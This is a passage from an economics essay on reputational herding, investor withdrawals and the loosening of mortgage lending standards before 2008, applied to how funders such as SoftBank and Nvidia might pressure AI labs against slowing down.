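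A cascade can be wrong nearly as often as a person deciding alone. Bikhchandani and Sharma calculate that when each signal is right 55% of the time, the eventual cascade is wrong 43% of the time, compared with 45% for a person relying on one signal.

Reputational herding and cascades differ in how much bad news it takes to end them. If gains and losses are equal, people investing their own money stop when the chance of success falls below 50%. In the first example with Ana and Ben, suppose bad public news arrives after Ana has invested. Copying her is still safer for Ben's reputation until the chance of success falls to roughly 10%. Bikhchandani and Sharma call both kinds of herd fragile because they rest on little information, but in this example concern for reputation makes the herd much harder to break.

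Prices can also prevent cascades. In a share market, each purchase raises the price, so Cleo would have to pay for the good news that Ana's purchase revealed. She would then buy only if her own signal were good. Cascades can still form if traders do not know how well informed the others are. They also seem more likely in private funding rounds, where investors often buy at one agreed valuation, so an early commitment from a famous investor does not raise the price for the next investor.

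### Banks that hide their bad loans

Unlike Ana and Ben, who each make one decision and cannot hide how it turned out, bankers can hide a bad loan for a while. Rajan (1994), in *Why Bank Credit Policies Fluctuate*, used this to explain why banks lend too freely in good times. According to *Portfolio and Financing Adjustments for US Banks* (2006), his theory's two key assumptions are that banks can briefly overstate their earnings, and that investors pay more attention to a manager's ability in normal times than in recessions, when they expect every manager to do badly.

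In a hypothetical case, a borrower cannot repay a bank loan. If the bank ends the loan now, it must report a loss of $4 million. If it lends the borrower enough to keep up the interest payments, the loan looks healthy this year, but the bank expects to lose $6 million later. A manager who cared about the bank's long-term value would take the smaller loss. But if other banks are reporting good results, a loss now suggests that this manager chose borrowers badly, so the manager extends the loan. Managers at other banks do the same, and each bank's good results make it harder for the others to admit a loss.

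The pressure eases when bad news hits the whole region. A loss is then much weaker evidence about any one manager, so banks recognise their bad loans and tighten credit at about the same time. They are therefore too lax in the boom and become strict when borrowers are already in trouble.

Rajan found that evidence from the New England banking crisis of the early 1990s was consistent with the theory, but other theories predict similar swings in lending. *Portfolio and Financing Adjustments for US Banks* discusses Rajan's account alongside explanations of the "credit crunch", and the model in *Endogenous screening, credit crunches, and competition in laxity* produces sudden changes in lending policy without assuming that bankers are short-sighted. So a cycle of loose and tight lending does not by itself show that managers were protecting their reputations. It would be better evidence if managers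 delayed reporting losses while their rivals looked healthy, then reported them once their rivals reported losses too.

### What Charles Prince's remark can prove

Charles Prince, the chief executive of the US bank Citigroup, gave the best-known description of a banker staying in a boom. In July 2007 he told the *Financial Times* that things would be complicated when the music stopped, but that until then "you've got to get up and dance". The article, partly reproduced in Popik's *We have to dance until the music stops*, was about lending to private-equity firms that buy companies with borrowed money. Time reported that Prince denied Citigroup was pulling back. He thought so much money was available that trouble in the US subprime mortgage market would not end the boom. He left within four months, after a 57% fall in quarterly profit and $11 billion of new write-downs, according to CNNMoney.

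The remark shows that the head of a very large lender expected the boom to end eventually and kept lending anyway. It doesn't show that he ignored a private warning, as Ben does. Evans (2010), in *Then and now*, quotes Prince's later testimony that Citigroup's management, starting with him, did not foresee what was coming. Prince had reason to say this, since missing a danger sounds better than seeing it and carrying on, but nothing in the interview contradicts him.

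His motive is also unclear. Time's writer thought it would make little sense for Citigroup to give up several years of fees without knowing when the boom would end, which could explain his behaviour without any concern for reputation. Kay (2008), in *Bankers, like gangs, just get carried away*, saw group behaviour rather than a response to economic incentives, and pointed out that financial panics are much older than Wall Street bonuses. Prince may have been copying other bankers, chasing fees, trying to keep clients or sharing the general optimism, and we cannot tell which from one sentence.

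The remark is especially weak evidence about mortgages. Prince again said that it concerned buy-out loans when he explained it to the official crisis inquiry in 2010, as Naked Capitalism's *Citigroup's Chuck Prince confirms that risky behavior drives out prudent when risk is rewarded* (2010) reports. Popik attributes the results that preceded his departure mainly to mortgage-related securities. His departure is consistent with the theory even though many other bankers were wrong too, because the theory predicts only that he would have fared worse had he been wrong alone. Popik adds that he left with a $38 million pay package.

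### Whether professionals herd

Lütje's *To be good or to be better* (2009), a questionnaire survey of asset managers, reports evidence that some herd to protect their reputations. It compares them with managers who try to outperform their competitors. The herding managers described themselves as more risk-averse, yet they were willing to take more risk than the others in a hypothetical short-term contest. Lütje attributes this to a fear of falling out of the herd. If so, a cautious manager may still take risks when everyone else does. These answers were self-reported, though, and the managers might act differently with real money.

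Trading records show what managers did but not why. In *Do Institutional Investors Destabilize Stock Prices?*, Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny examined the quarterly holdings of 769 pension funds between 1985 and 1989 to see whether managers bought or sold the same shares at the same time. They found no evidence of substantial herding except in small companies' shares. Later studies have found more herding. In *The Price Impact of Institutional Herding*, Dasgupta, Prat and Verardo summarise a large body of evidence that money managers trade too much in the direction of other managers' recent trades. After such herding, prices tend to keep moving the same way for a while but reverse over longer periods.

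Dasgupta and colleagues explain this pattern with a model in which a fund manager cares about trading profit plus *β* times reputation. After others have bought, a manager with bad news about the share is reluctant to sell, because selling would make the manager look ill-informed. A manager with good news will pay more than the share is worth, because buying also improves reputation. Traders who keep their own profits have no such reason to overpay and tend to trade against the herd. If *β* is zero, fund managers follow their own information.

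The pattern fits reputational herding, but similar trades can have other causes. Managers may respond to the same public news, which Bikhchandani and Sharma call spurious herding, or they may learn from each other. Investment Executive's *Money managers influence one another* describes a study by Hong, Kubik and Stein of fund managers in the same city. When managers at other firms in the city increased their holdings of a share by 1%, a fund's holding rose by about 0.2%. Hong, Kubik and Stein attribute this to word of mouth in the study's title, so the effect looks more like a result of shared information than of fear for reputations.

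*Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* offers a more direct test by comparing stock analysts who won an award with runners-up of similar ability, so the two groups differ mainly in reputation. Its results are broadly consistent with a model in which a strong reputation makes people less likely to herd, because they trust their own information more and a mistake would harm them less. This is better evidence than matching trades, although an analyst who publishes an unusual forecast risks much less than a manager who turns down a large investment.

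### When it pays to stand out

The award study also suggests which managers might avoid copying others. *The delegated portfolio management problem* (2009) presents a model in which financial firms with good reputations invest in private information, while those with poor reputations copy others. More disclosure can then backfire, because it makes copying easier. Lütje cites earlier findings that inexperienced forecasters stay close to the consensus and make bolder forecasts once they are established.

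Ottaviani and Sørensen show how sure of their own ability managers must be before they will disagree. Suppose again that half of all managers are able and that an able manager's signal is right 80% of the time. If able managers all see the same signal, Ben will contradict Ana only if he has private reason to think there is at least a 67% chance that he is able. If their signals are independent, 55% is enough. Managers who know they are less able may then also contradict others, because disagreement has become a sign of confidence. These decisions can be as bad as herding. So an investor's unpopular position is weak evidence that the investor knows something.

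### An AI investor with private doubts

Suppose a partner at an investment firm privately thinks AI labs are moving too fast, and the firm is considering a large stake in one that well-known investors have already funded. If the partner refuses and the lab prospers, clients will see a mistake that the partner made alone. But if the partner invests and the lab fails, many respected firms will have made the same mistake.

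Two conditions of the model hold fairly well for investors in AI labs. Their choices are visible, since labs announce their large funding rounds and often name the investors. Blame is also likely to be shared. Investors see many of the same benchmark results and revenue figures, so if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong for the same reasons. An investor who lost money on OpenAI could point out that Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank had also invested.

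In the model, however, employers eventually learn whether refusing was right, which is much less likely with AI safety. If a lab withholds a model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos, and a rival releases a similar one without mishap, the cautious lab looks mistaken, even though a release with a 10% risk of disaster would usually go without mishap too. And after a large enough catastrophe, the people who refused may have no careers left in which to benefit from having been right. So the reward for being the only one who was right is probably even smaller than in the model.

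Other features of the industry give some managers less reason to herd. A founder with voting control is hard to dismiss, and a large shareholding makes profit matter more to the founder relative to reputation. Such a founder risks less than a hired manager by disagreeing with rivals, but may still choose to move fast for other reasons, including the rewards of being first.

Some funders also want to be contrarian, because backing a company that others have overlooked can build their reputation. This is more likely to help a neglected lab than to restrain a popular one, because an investor who backs an unlikely winner can point to the profit, but one who turns down a popular lab can't show they were right unless it fails. A cautious lab could benefit if contrarian funders thought the market undervalued its caution.

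The small number of frontier labs matters too, although two managers are enough to produce herding in Scharfstein and Stein's model. With so few labs, outsiders can examine each decision closely and executives can talk to each other directly. One lab's choice also affects the others' results. In the model, Ben's refusal has no effect on whether Ana's investment succeeds, but a lab that slows down may reduce the danger for everyone or leave more of the market to its rivals. An executive who keeps up with those rivals may therefore be responding to the race, with no concern for reputation.

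Reputational herding would be easier to recognise if we could compare records of executives' private doubts with their later decisions. Rajan's theory also suggests that if managers fear being the only one to admit a problem, labs will hold back news of safety failures while their rivals appear to have none, then publicly disclose them in a cluster soon after one lab goes first. Such a cluster could also arise if all the labs found the same flaw at the same time, so it would matter when each lab discovered its problem.

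If managers mainly fear standing alone, acting together should help. The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition together took much less personal risk than each would have alone. But signing a petition is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, and an executive who signed could still reasonably refuse to be the first to slow down.

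## How investors withdraw money from those who stand aside

A manager willing to be wrong alone still needs clients who will leave their money in place. Most professional investors manage other people's money, and those people judge them largely on recent results. A venture fund answers to the pension funds and endowments that back it, and a listed company such as SoftBank answers to its shareholders and lenders. If AI funders depend on money that grows after good recent results and shrinks after poor ones, selection against caution can happen among the funders themselves. Funders that refuse to back fast-moving labs will shrink, and the others will control more of the money.

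### Being right too early

Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, model specialist managers who know what an asset is worth and clients who do not. The asset will certainly be worth $1 in the end, but other traders are too pessimistic, so the price starts at 90 cents. It may recover in the next period, or the pessimism may first get worse. If a fund has invested all its money, its size in the next period is

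*F*₂ = *F*₁ × (1 + *a* × *r*),

where *F*₁ is its size now, *r* is its return and *a* is the clients' sensitivity to results. The model assumes that managers in other markets earn nothing, so any loss looks bad by comparison. If *a* is 1, the fund shrinks only by what it lost. If *a* is higher, clients also withdraw money after a loss and add money after a gain.

In the paper's example, *a* is 1.2 and the price falls from 90 cents to 76 cents. For every $100 it managed, the fund loses $15 on the asset and clients withdraw another $3. Anyone who buys at 76 cents is certain to gain 31%, compared with 11% at 90 cents. But to pay the withdrawals, the fund must sell about 4% of its holdings just when the asset is the best bargain.

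Withdrawing money after a loss is reasonable where managers differ widely in skill, because clients can't tell whether the loss came from bad luck, other traders' worsening mistake or the manager's poor judgment. Shleifer and Vishny expect clients to be quickest to leave new funds, which have no long record to weigh against a bad year.

Clients can also withdraw money from a manager who refuses to buy something overpriced. In a made-up example, a sceptical fund with $10 billion avoids a boom and earns 5% a year, while rival funds earn 30% a year for three years and then lose 60%. Clients withdraw 1% of the sceptical fund's money for each percentage point by which it trails its rivals, and add 1% for each point by which it leads.

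| End of year | Money in the sceptical fund | $100 left with the sceptic | $100 left with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8.0 billion | $105 | $130 |
| 2 | $6.4 billion | $110 | $169 |
| 3 | $5.1 billion | $116 | $220 |
| 4 | $8.7 billion, if still open | $122 | $88 |

The sceptic was right, and clients who stayed for all four years did better than those who left. But if the fund needed $5.5 billion to cover its costs, it would have closed at the end of the third year, just before the crash. It would have survived if the crash had come a year earlier, and the sceptic may never have claimed to know when the crash would come.

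A fund can protect itself by forbidding withdrawals for a few years, but Shleifer and Vishny note that such terms are uncommon because they can leave clients stuck with a bad manager. Borrowing makes a fund more vulnerable, since lenders usually demand repayment once the value of their collateral falls close to the debt. Managers may also give up a position before anyone withdraws, because they fear that a further loss would start a rush of withdrawals, and in that case the incentive changes the fund's behaviour without any selection.

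### Why informed investors join a boom

Investors may stay in a boom they distrust even without pressure from clients. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) models investors who know that a price is too high but not when the others will sell. No single investor can bring the price down, but it collapses once enough of them have sold, and only the first to sell get the high price. Each investor therefore wants to hold until just before the rest sell, without knowing how long the others have known that the price is too high.

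Waiting to sell an overpriced share can be profitable. Suppose the share gains 3% in a month without a crash and loses 40% in a month with one, while cash earns 0.4%. An investor who cares only about the average return should keep the share as long as the chance of a crash that month is below about 6%, even if they are quite sure that a crash will come within two years.

The model also depends on traders who are less than fully rational and keep buying. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, Levin (2006) explains that a market of fully rational traders who start from the same beliefs would not sustain a bubble. Public news can have a larger effect than its content justifies, because it lets informed investors sell at the same time.

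These theories suggest different remedies. Patient clients would protect the manager in Shleifer and Vishny's model, but they would not be enough in Abreu and Brunnermeier's, where investors would ride the boom even with their own money.

### The technology boom of the late 1990s

There is good evidence that investors move their money in response to how funds perform. *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004) cites a 1997 study by Chevalier and Ellison, which found that investors withdraw money from mutual funds that perform badly. It also cites a 2002 study by Agarwal, Daniel and Naik, which found a similar pattern among hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for wealthy and institutional clients. Investors withdrew money from the hedge funds despite contract terms designed to prevent it. Chevalier and Ellison also found that mutual funds changed the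 riskiness of their portfolios late in the year in ways that fitted the incentives created by investors' response to performance.

Brunnermeier and Nagel examined the quarterly shareholdings of 53 hedge fund managers from 1998 to 2000. They focused on the Nasdaq shares with the highest prices relative to sales, mostly technology shares. These quadrupled in about two years, then lost more than half of that gain between March 2000 and the end of the year. When the market peaked in March 2000, these shares made up 31% of the hedge funds' shareholdings, compared with 21% of the whole market. The funds' returns showed that they were not secretly betting against these shares.

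Many hedge fund managers seem to have timed their technology investments deliberately. On average, hedge funds held 0.54% of a technology company one quarter before its share price peaked and 0.40% at the end of the peak quarter. Their technology holdings beat similar shares by about 4.5% a quarter, but over only twelve quarters, so luck could explain some of this. Abreu and Brunnermeier's theory predicts this pattern, but managers who feared losing clients might be expected to trade in roughly the same way, and the holdings alone aren't enough to tell these motives apart.

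Flows into and out of two funds give more direct evidence about clients. At the end of 1998, Tiger Management and Soros Fund Management held similar shares of their portfolios in technology. During 1999 Tiger sold virtually all of its technology holdings, while Soros raised its share from under 20% to about 60% in a single quarter. Money then flowed into Soros's Quantum Fund and out of Tiger's Jaguar Fund. In October 1999 Tiger made clients wait six months instead of three to get their money back, but they still withdrew about 25% of Jaguar's assets in the last quarter of the year. Julian Robertson, who ran Tiger, announced its liquidation in March 2000, just as technology shares began to fall. By then the firm had shrunk from about $22 billion in 1998 to about $6 billion. Avoiding technology shares was only part of the reason, since Tiger had also lost heavily on other bets, including one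 on the yen in 1998.

Soros was sceptical of the boom at first. Its chief investment officer, Stanley Druckenmiller, said the firm had been "too early in calling the bursting of the internet bubble". The firm changed course while it was still in business and bought technology shares. Its Quantum fund was still heavily invested in them when they fell, and its clients withdrew money too, but they did so later than clients of the funds that stood aside, and Quantum survived.

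Tony Dye's career followed a similar course to Robertson's. As chief investment officer of Phillips & Drew, a London fund manager, he spent years warning that shares were too expensive, and the firm lost many pension clients as the market kept rising. He left in early 2000, close to the market's peak.

Other sceptics kept their businesses. Jeremy Grantham's investment firm, GMO, avoided technology shares, and its clients withdrew a large part of their money, but it stayed open and attracted much more after the crash. Omega Advisors, one of the five largest managers in Brunnermeier and Nagel's sample, held about as little technology stock as Tiger and remained in business for many years. Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway also stayed out. Its share price fell by about a fifth in 1999, but shareholders who wanted to leave had to sell their shares to other investors, so the company did not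 have to return any money.

Hombert and Thesmar's *Limits of Limits of Arbitrage* uses a related model to predict that funds with stable money rebound more strongly after poor results, because they can keep their positions until prices recover. Berkshire fits this prediction. Tiger and Dye are famous partly because they gave up close to the peak, so their cases probably make the usual penalty look worse than it is. Even so, Tiger's clients left fast enough to overwhelm a large, well-known firm.

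### Venture funds and their backers

A venture fund's limited partners, the pension funds and endowments that supply its money, usually commit it for about ten years and cannot withdraw it early. One bad year is therefore much less dangerous to a venture manager than it was to Robertson.

Investors judge a manager when the manager raises the next fund, often after only three or four years. Most of the companies in the current fund are still private at that point, and their reported values depend largely on recent funding rounds. A fund that owns part of an AI lab can report a gain as soon as someone else pays more for the lab's shares. Suppose labs make up a fifth of rival funds' portfolios and triple in value. A fund that declined to invest in them will trail by 40 percentage points when its manager next raises money, if its other investments did equally well.

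Investors in a private lab cannot easily take their money back. Shleifer and Vishny point out that ordinary companies are less vulnerable to withdrawals than investment funds are, because the companies' capital is tied up in assets that are hard to sell. A lab that slows down therefore keeps the money it has already raised. It comes under pressure at its next funding round, or sooner if one of its funders has borrowed against shares in the lab.

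### SoftBank's loans

SoftBank has borrowed heavily to invest in OpenAI, and the bet looked very successful at first. Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025) reports a record net profit of 2.9 trillion yen for April to September 2025, when SoftBank gained almost 2.2 trillion yen on OpenAI. In October, SoftBank sold its whole stake in Nvidia for $5.83 billion and planned to put part of the proceeds into OpenAI.

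Singh reports in *OpenAI Is SoftBank's Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* that SoftBank had invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI by November 2026, for a stake of about 13%. At the end of September, SoftBank valued the $54.6 billion it had invested by then at $99.6 billion. The $45 billion gain was unrealised, and a 45% fall in OpenAI's value would have erased it.

In March 2026 SoftBank arranged a $40 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan that a company expects to replace with more permanent financing. The Next Web's *SoftBank seeks a second $10bn loan against its OpenAI stake* reports that SoftBank asked lenders in April for $10 billion secured on its OpenAI shares, but they could not agree on what the shares were worth. SoftBank cut the target to $6 billion in May. The smaller loan also stalled in June because lenders doubted the valuation and worried about the risks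 of private AI investments, according to The American Bazaar's *SoftBank faces setback in bid for OpenAI-backed financing* (2026).

SoftBank revived the $10 billion plan in July and added a corporate guarantee, which gives lenders a claim on SoftBank itself (Stanciuc, 2026, *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders*). The loan later went through. Singh explains that its formal collateral is a cash account rather than the OpenAI shares. But if the value of those shares falls significantly, SoftBank may have to add cash or repay the loan.

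SoftBank's debts give it a reason to dislike a pause at OpenAI. If a pause lowered OpenAI's valuation, SoftBank might need cash immediately, even if OpenAI would be worth more in the long run. An investor without debts would not have this problem. Declining a future OpenAI round could also leave SoftBank needing cash, because a refusal from such a large investor might itself lower the valuation. SoftBank has another interest in OpenAI's growth, because its energy company is expected to build and own an eight-gigawatt data centre complex in Ohio and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years.

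The pressure from lenders is easy to overstate. SoftBank Group announced in *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans* (2026) that it would repay the remaining $25.9 billion of its bridge loan in September, about six months early. Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026) reports that around 20 banks joined another loan that month, for more than the $10 billion SoftBank had first sought. By then SoftBank had raised about $37 billion that year and was considering a bond sale of up to $20 billion.

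How indebted this makes SoftBank depends on which debts one counts. SoftBank's own policy is to limit debt to 25% of the value of its assets in normal times. The credit-rating agency S&P, which includes loans backed by shares in the companies SoftBank owns, put the ratio at 33% in March, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *SoftBank's AI Funding Plans to Face Reckoning at Earnings*. S&P improved its outlook for SoftBank in July because shares in Arm, the chip designer SoftBank controls, had risen. A general fall in AI-related shares could therefore lower the value of SoftBank's stake in OpenAI and make it harder for SoftBank to borrow against its other holdings.

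SoftBank's shareholders may also punish it when labs slow down. On 14 September its shares fell by as much as 13%. Altman had just said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 while it dealt with safety concerns, and several AI executives had called for slower development. The fall is weak evidence that shareholders objected to caution itself, because a later listing also delays SoftBank's best chance to sell some of its stake, and news of the larger loan came out at the same time.

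### Suppliers that invest in their customers

A chip supplier can profit from a lab both by owning its shares and by selling it chips. In September 2026 Nvidia was in talks to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic's public share sale, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks to invest in Anthropic's mega IPO, sources say* (2026). Nvidia would have been an anchor investor, which commits money before the general sale. Anthropic relies heavily on Nvidia's chips.

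Suppose a supplier invests $10 billion in a lab, which spends all of it on the supplier's chips. If the chips cost $3 billion to make, the supplier earns $7 billion in gross profit and has in effect paid $3 billion for its shares. It could therefore accept a share price that a pension fund would refuse. The advantage disappears if the lab would have bought the chips anyway, and shrinks if the lab buys fewer chips because it has paused training. Amazon's investment in OpenAI works in much the same way to the extent that OpenAI spends the money on Amazon's computing power.

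Suppliers may not object to every kind of caution. A lab that moves its chips from capability research to safety research still has to buy them. Nvidia also funds several competing developers. Three days before the report about Anthropic, it had backed a €3 billion round for the French lab Mistral (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia may put $10bn into Anthropic's IPO*). If one lab slows down and its rivals buy the chips it no longer wants, Nvidia loses little. It would lose much more if all the labs slowed together. A supplier may therefore tolerate one cautious lab and still oppose the industry-wide rule that would do most to reduce the danger. SoftBank's position is almost the opposite, because its largest bet depends on one lab keeping its lead.

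### Who could afford to say no

The funders best able to decline a funding round have money that backers cannot quickly withdraw, few debts and no need to match a rival's results every year. Large technology companies largely fit this description because they can invest from their own profits, but those that sell chips or computing power also gain from the labs' growth. Some foundations and family investment offices have stable money and nothing to sell to the labs, but few could replace a $30 billion investment, so their refusal would matter less.

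Lenders give up little by refusing, because a loan to a successful company earns only interest, while a shareholder may multiply the original investment. The lenders who hesitated over SoftBank's loan in June could therefore wait without missing a huge gain, and by waiting they secured a guarantee. They were protecting themselves against default, and the guarantee did nothing to make AI safer. Financial concerns, in this case about price, may also explain why some investors reduced their commitments to OpenAI in October.

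It is hard to find public cases of funders refusing to back a frontier lab because its technology might harm outsiders. Some refusals may go unreported, since investors announce the stakes they buy but rarely the ones they turn down. Without more public cases, nobody can compare how these funders fared with how those who invested did.

A refusal on safety grounds may also be harder to sustain than Robertson's. He thought technology shares were overpriced, so his clients could expect to benefit if they waited long enough. A funder who declines a lab because of the risk it poses to others may be giving up a profit that never turns into a loss. Patient backers would still object if they cared only about returns, so even with a long ban on withdrawals, the funder needs backers who have agreed in advance to earn less.

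## How careful lenders lost ground before the 2008 crisis

Mortgage lending in the United States between about 2002 and 2007 is probably the best-documented case of an industry that became less careful while its firms competed. Most US lenders must report the outcome of each mortgage application, so economists can compare cities where lending grew quickly with cities where it did not. These records also help to separate selection, where business moves to laxer lenders, from incentive, where existing lenders become laxer. No similar records exist for AI labs.

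### New lenders and new buyers

Lending standards are the conditions a borrower must meet to get a loan, such as proof of income, a deposit and a minimum credit score. Subprime loans go to people who don't meet the usual conditions, and they cost the borrower more. Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven (2009), in *Credit Booms and Lending Standards*, report that subprime lending almost tripled between 2000 and 2006, to $600 billion a year, and grew from 9% to 20% of all new mortgages. Large financial institutions began making these loans for the first time.

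Much of the money came through securitisation. A lender that might once have kept a mortgage for decades could sell it within months, usually to an investment bank. The bank pooled thousands of loans and sold investors claims on the repayments. Some investors were first in line to be paid, so rating agencies could give their securities the top grade, triple-A, even though many of the underlying loans were risky. Lenders securitised less than 30% of subprime lending in 1995 and more than 80% in 2006, according to *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2008).

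Demand for these securities was strong because foreign investors wanted investments that were almost as safe as US government debt but paid slightly more. The economist Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas told the FCIC, the official US inquiry into the crisis, that this demand created an "irresistible profit opportunity" for American finance.

A strict lender could lose a lot of business in such a market. Wells Fargo, one of the largest US mortgage lenders, refused to offer "option" mortgages, which let borrowers pay less than the interest due and add the rest to their debt. The bank later estimated that it had lost 2% to 4% of the national market as a result, or $60 billion to $120 billion of loans in 2006 alone. The estimate is the bank's own and came after the market had turned, when its refusal looked wise, but firms rarely try to measure how much business they lose by being cautious.

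### When checking borrowers stops paying

Lending standards can fall in a boom because careful checking can become unprofitable, even for a sensible lender. *Lending Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2006) shows how. Each bank knows which of its own past customers are bad risks, but other banks do not. People rejected by one bank therefore apply to another, which cannot tell them apart from other new applicants.

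Suppose 20 applicants have already been rejected elsewhere, and all of them are bad risks. Among applicants new to the market, one in ten is a bad risk. With 40 new applicants, the pool contains 24 bad risks out of 60, or 40%. With 180 new applicants, it contains 38 out of 200, or 19%. The larger pool has more bad risks, but each applicant in it is more likely to be good.

In a made-up example, a good loan earns the lender $6,000, a bad one loses $10,000, and a check that identifies every bad risk costs $3,000 per applicant.

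| | 40 new applicants | 180 new applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Bad risks in the pool | 40% | 19% |
| Profit per applicant if the lender checks everyone | $600 | $1,860 |
| Profit per applicant if the lender checks nobody | −$400 | $2,960 |

Checking applicants is profitable in the small market but not in the large one. It stops being profitable when the number of new applicants reaches 70, at which point 30% of the pool is bad.

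A lender that kept checking in the large market would still make money at first. But if its rivals used their higher profits to cut their charges by $2,500 a loan, they would still earn $460 per applicant, while a lender that matched the cut and kept checking would lose $165. It could either stop checking or keep its price and lose its customers.

Unlike the bankers in Rajan's theory, the lenders in this example don't hide losses or copy rivals to protect their reputations. Dell'Ariccia and Marquez find that the lower standards come with a larger total gain for banks and borrowers, but also make a financial crisis more likely. The profit in the example depends on the assumption that each bad loan loses $10,000. If house prices fall and each loses $30,000 instead, the unchecked pool goes from a profit of $2,960 per applicant to a loss of $840. Every lender that stopped checking takes this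 loss at about the same time.

### What happened to rejection rates

In their 2009 study of subprime lending, Dell'Ariccia and colleagues tested whether standards fell in this way, using data on more than 50 million mortgage applications in 387 metropolitan areas from 2000 to 2006. Their main measure was the denial rate, the share of applications that lenders turned down. A falling denial rate might only mean better applicants, so they allowed for local incomes, unemployment and house prices, and looked at changes within each area over time. They also used about 5 million applications from 2000 to estimate how lenders treated different kinds of applicant that year, then checked whether lenders later turned down fewer people than those estimates predicted.

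Subprime lenders loosened their standards as applications and competition increased. They rejected about half of all applications on average, but an increase of one standard deviation in applications, roughly the typical gap between one area and another, was associated with a denial rate 4 percentage points lower. A similar increase in the number of competing lenders was associated with a further fall of 3 points. Prime lenders, whose customers had better credit histories, did not loosen in this way. This fits the theory, since rejected borrowers are easier to identify when everyone has a long public record. Missed payments later rose most sharply in the areas where applications had grown fastest.

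When new lenders took a larger share of an area's subprime applications, the lenders already there began to reject fewer people. The newcomers could also borrow more cheaply, at 2.7% compared with 2.9%. The difference is only $400 a year on a $200,000 loan, but a local lender cannot remove it by being more careful.

Average denial rates suggest that the response of existing lenders mattered more than the arrival of laxer ones, which fits an explanation based on incentives better than one based on selection. Subprime newcomers rejected 47% of applicants on average, compared with 51% for existing lenders, and received about 8% of applications in a typical area each year. A year's new entry would therefore directly lower an area's denial rate by only about a third of a percentage point. The averages are crude, because the two groups may have had different applicants.

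The link between new competitors and lower lending standards is plausible but less secure than the link between local booms and lower standards, which looks solid. The data did not include borrowers' credit scores, and lenders may have entered areas for reasons the study could not measure. The published version, *Credit booms and lending standards* (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2012), presents growing demand for loans as the main force and says in its summary that lenders in fast-growing areas paid less attention to loan size relative to income.

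### The dispute over a credit score of 620

A lender that sells a loan may care less about whether the borrower repays. The 2009 study found lower denial rates where lenders sold more of their loans within a year, especially after 2003. But loans might be easier to sell in places where lenders were lax for other reasons.

Keys and colleagues looked for a better comparison in FICO credit scores, which most US lenders use to rank borrowers. Borrowers who score 619 and 621 are almost equally likely to repay. But Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages, had warned in their guidelines against lending below 620. Keys and colleagues argued that private buyers of subprime loans adopted 620 as a rule of thumb, which made loans just above it easier to sell. If selling loans makes lenders careless, borrowers just above 620 should default more often than those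 just below, even though their scores are slightly better.

The study covered more than a million securitised home loans made between 2001 and 2006. Among loans with little proof of income, more than twice as many came from just above the line as from just below it. Those above the line defaulted within two years 10–25% more often, which is roughly 5 to 12 extra defaults per thousand loans, given an average default rate of 5%. Among loans with full paperwork, for which the line was 600, there was no significant difference in defaults. This pattern is consistent with lenders cutting back on checks that a loan's buyer cannot see, such as asking whether a borrower's job is likely to last.

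In *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, Bubb and Kaufman interpret this evidence differently. The study covered only securitised loans, so it could not show whether the share of loans that lenders sold jumped at 620. Bubb and Kaufman's data also included loans that lenders had kept. The number of loans and the default rate both jumped at 620, but the share sold did not, so a difference in selling cannot explain the jump in defaults.

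Their explanation is that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac told lenders in the 1990s to examine applicants with credit scores below 620 more closely, and that lending software spread the rule. Borrowers just below 620 then defaulted less often than those just above it because lenders had examined them more closely. On this account, the cutoff is evidence that large mortgage buyers made lenders more careful.

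Keys and colleagues had tried to rule this out by studying New Jersey and Georgia, which passed laws against abusive lending and then weakened them. The jump in lending at a credit score of 620 shrank while the laws were strictly in force and returned afterwards. But the laws also restricted risky lending directly, so they could have changed defaults without affecting loan sales. Bubb and Kaufman found no effect of the laws on the share of loans sold.

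The two sides also disagree about which loans belong in the comparison. Keys and colleagues replied that loans for private buyers and loans for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac formed separate markets, and that mixing them hid the jump. Bubb and Kaufman answered that at least 18% of the loans in their main sample had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. They also found the same pattern among loans too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, which is hard to reconcile with the reply.

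The objection seriously weakens the 620 test, though it does not show that selling loans was harmless. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) used loans that banks had kept as well as loans they had sold, and again concluded that securitisation affected how lenders checked subprime borrowers with little paperwork. But Bubb and Kaufman note that lenders had already securitised 65% of new mortgages in 1993, compared with 68% in 2006, so selling loans was not enough by itself to make standards collapse. Who bought the loans, and what those buyers insisted on, probably mattered more.

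### Competition among the agencies that graded the risk

Investors who had never met the borrowers relied on rating agencies to judge the risk. The firm that issues a security usually pays for its rating and wants a high one. The agency is restrained by concern for its reputation, since investors will eventually ignore a rater that is often wrong. But a reputation is worth protecting only if it will bring in profits later, and a new competitor reduces those profits.

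*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examines how company ratings changed as Fitch grew into a serious rival to Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P). In the typical industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Where Fitch gained more, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings became less informative. Firms with a poor S&P rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms with a good one when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when its share was high.

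In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) reexamined the rise in ratings. They found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings once they allowed for hidden differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn had also tried to account for such differences, for instance by predicting each industry's later Fitch share from its 1995 share, so the disagreement is about whether Becker and Milbourn's methods were good enough.

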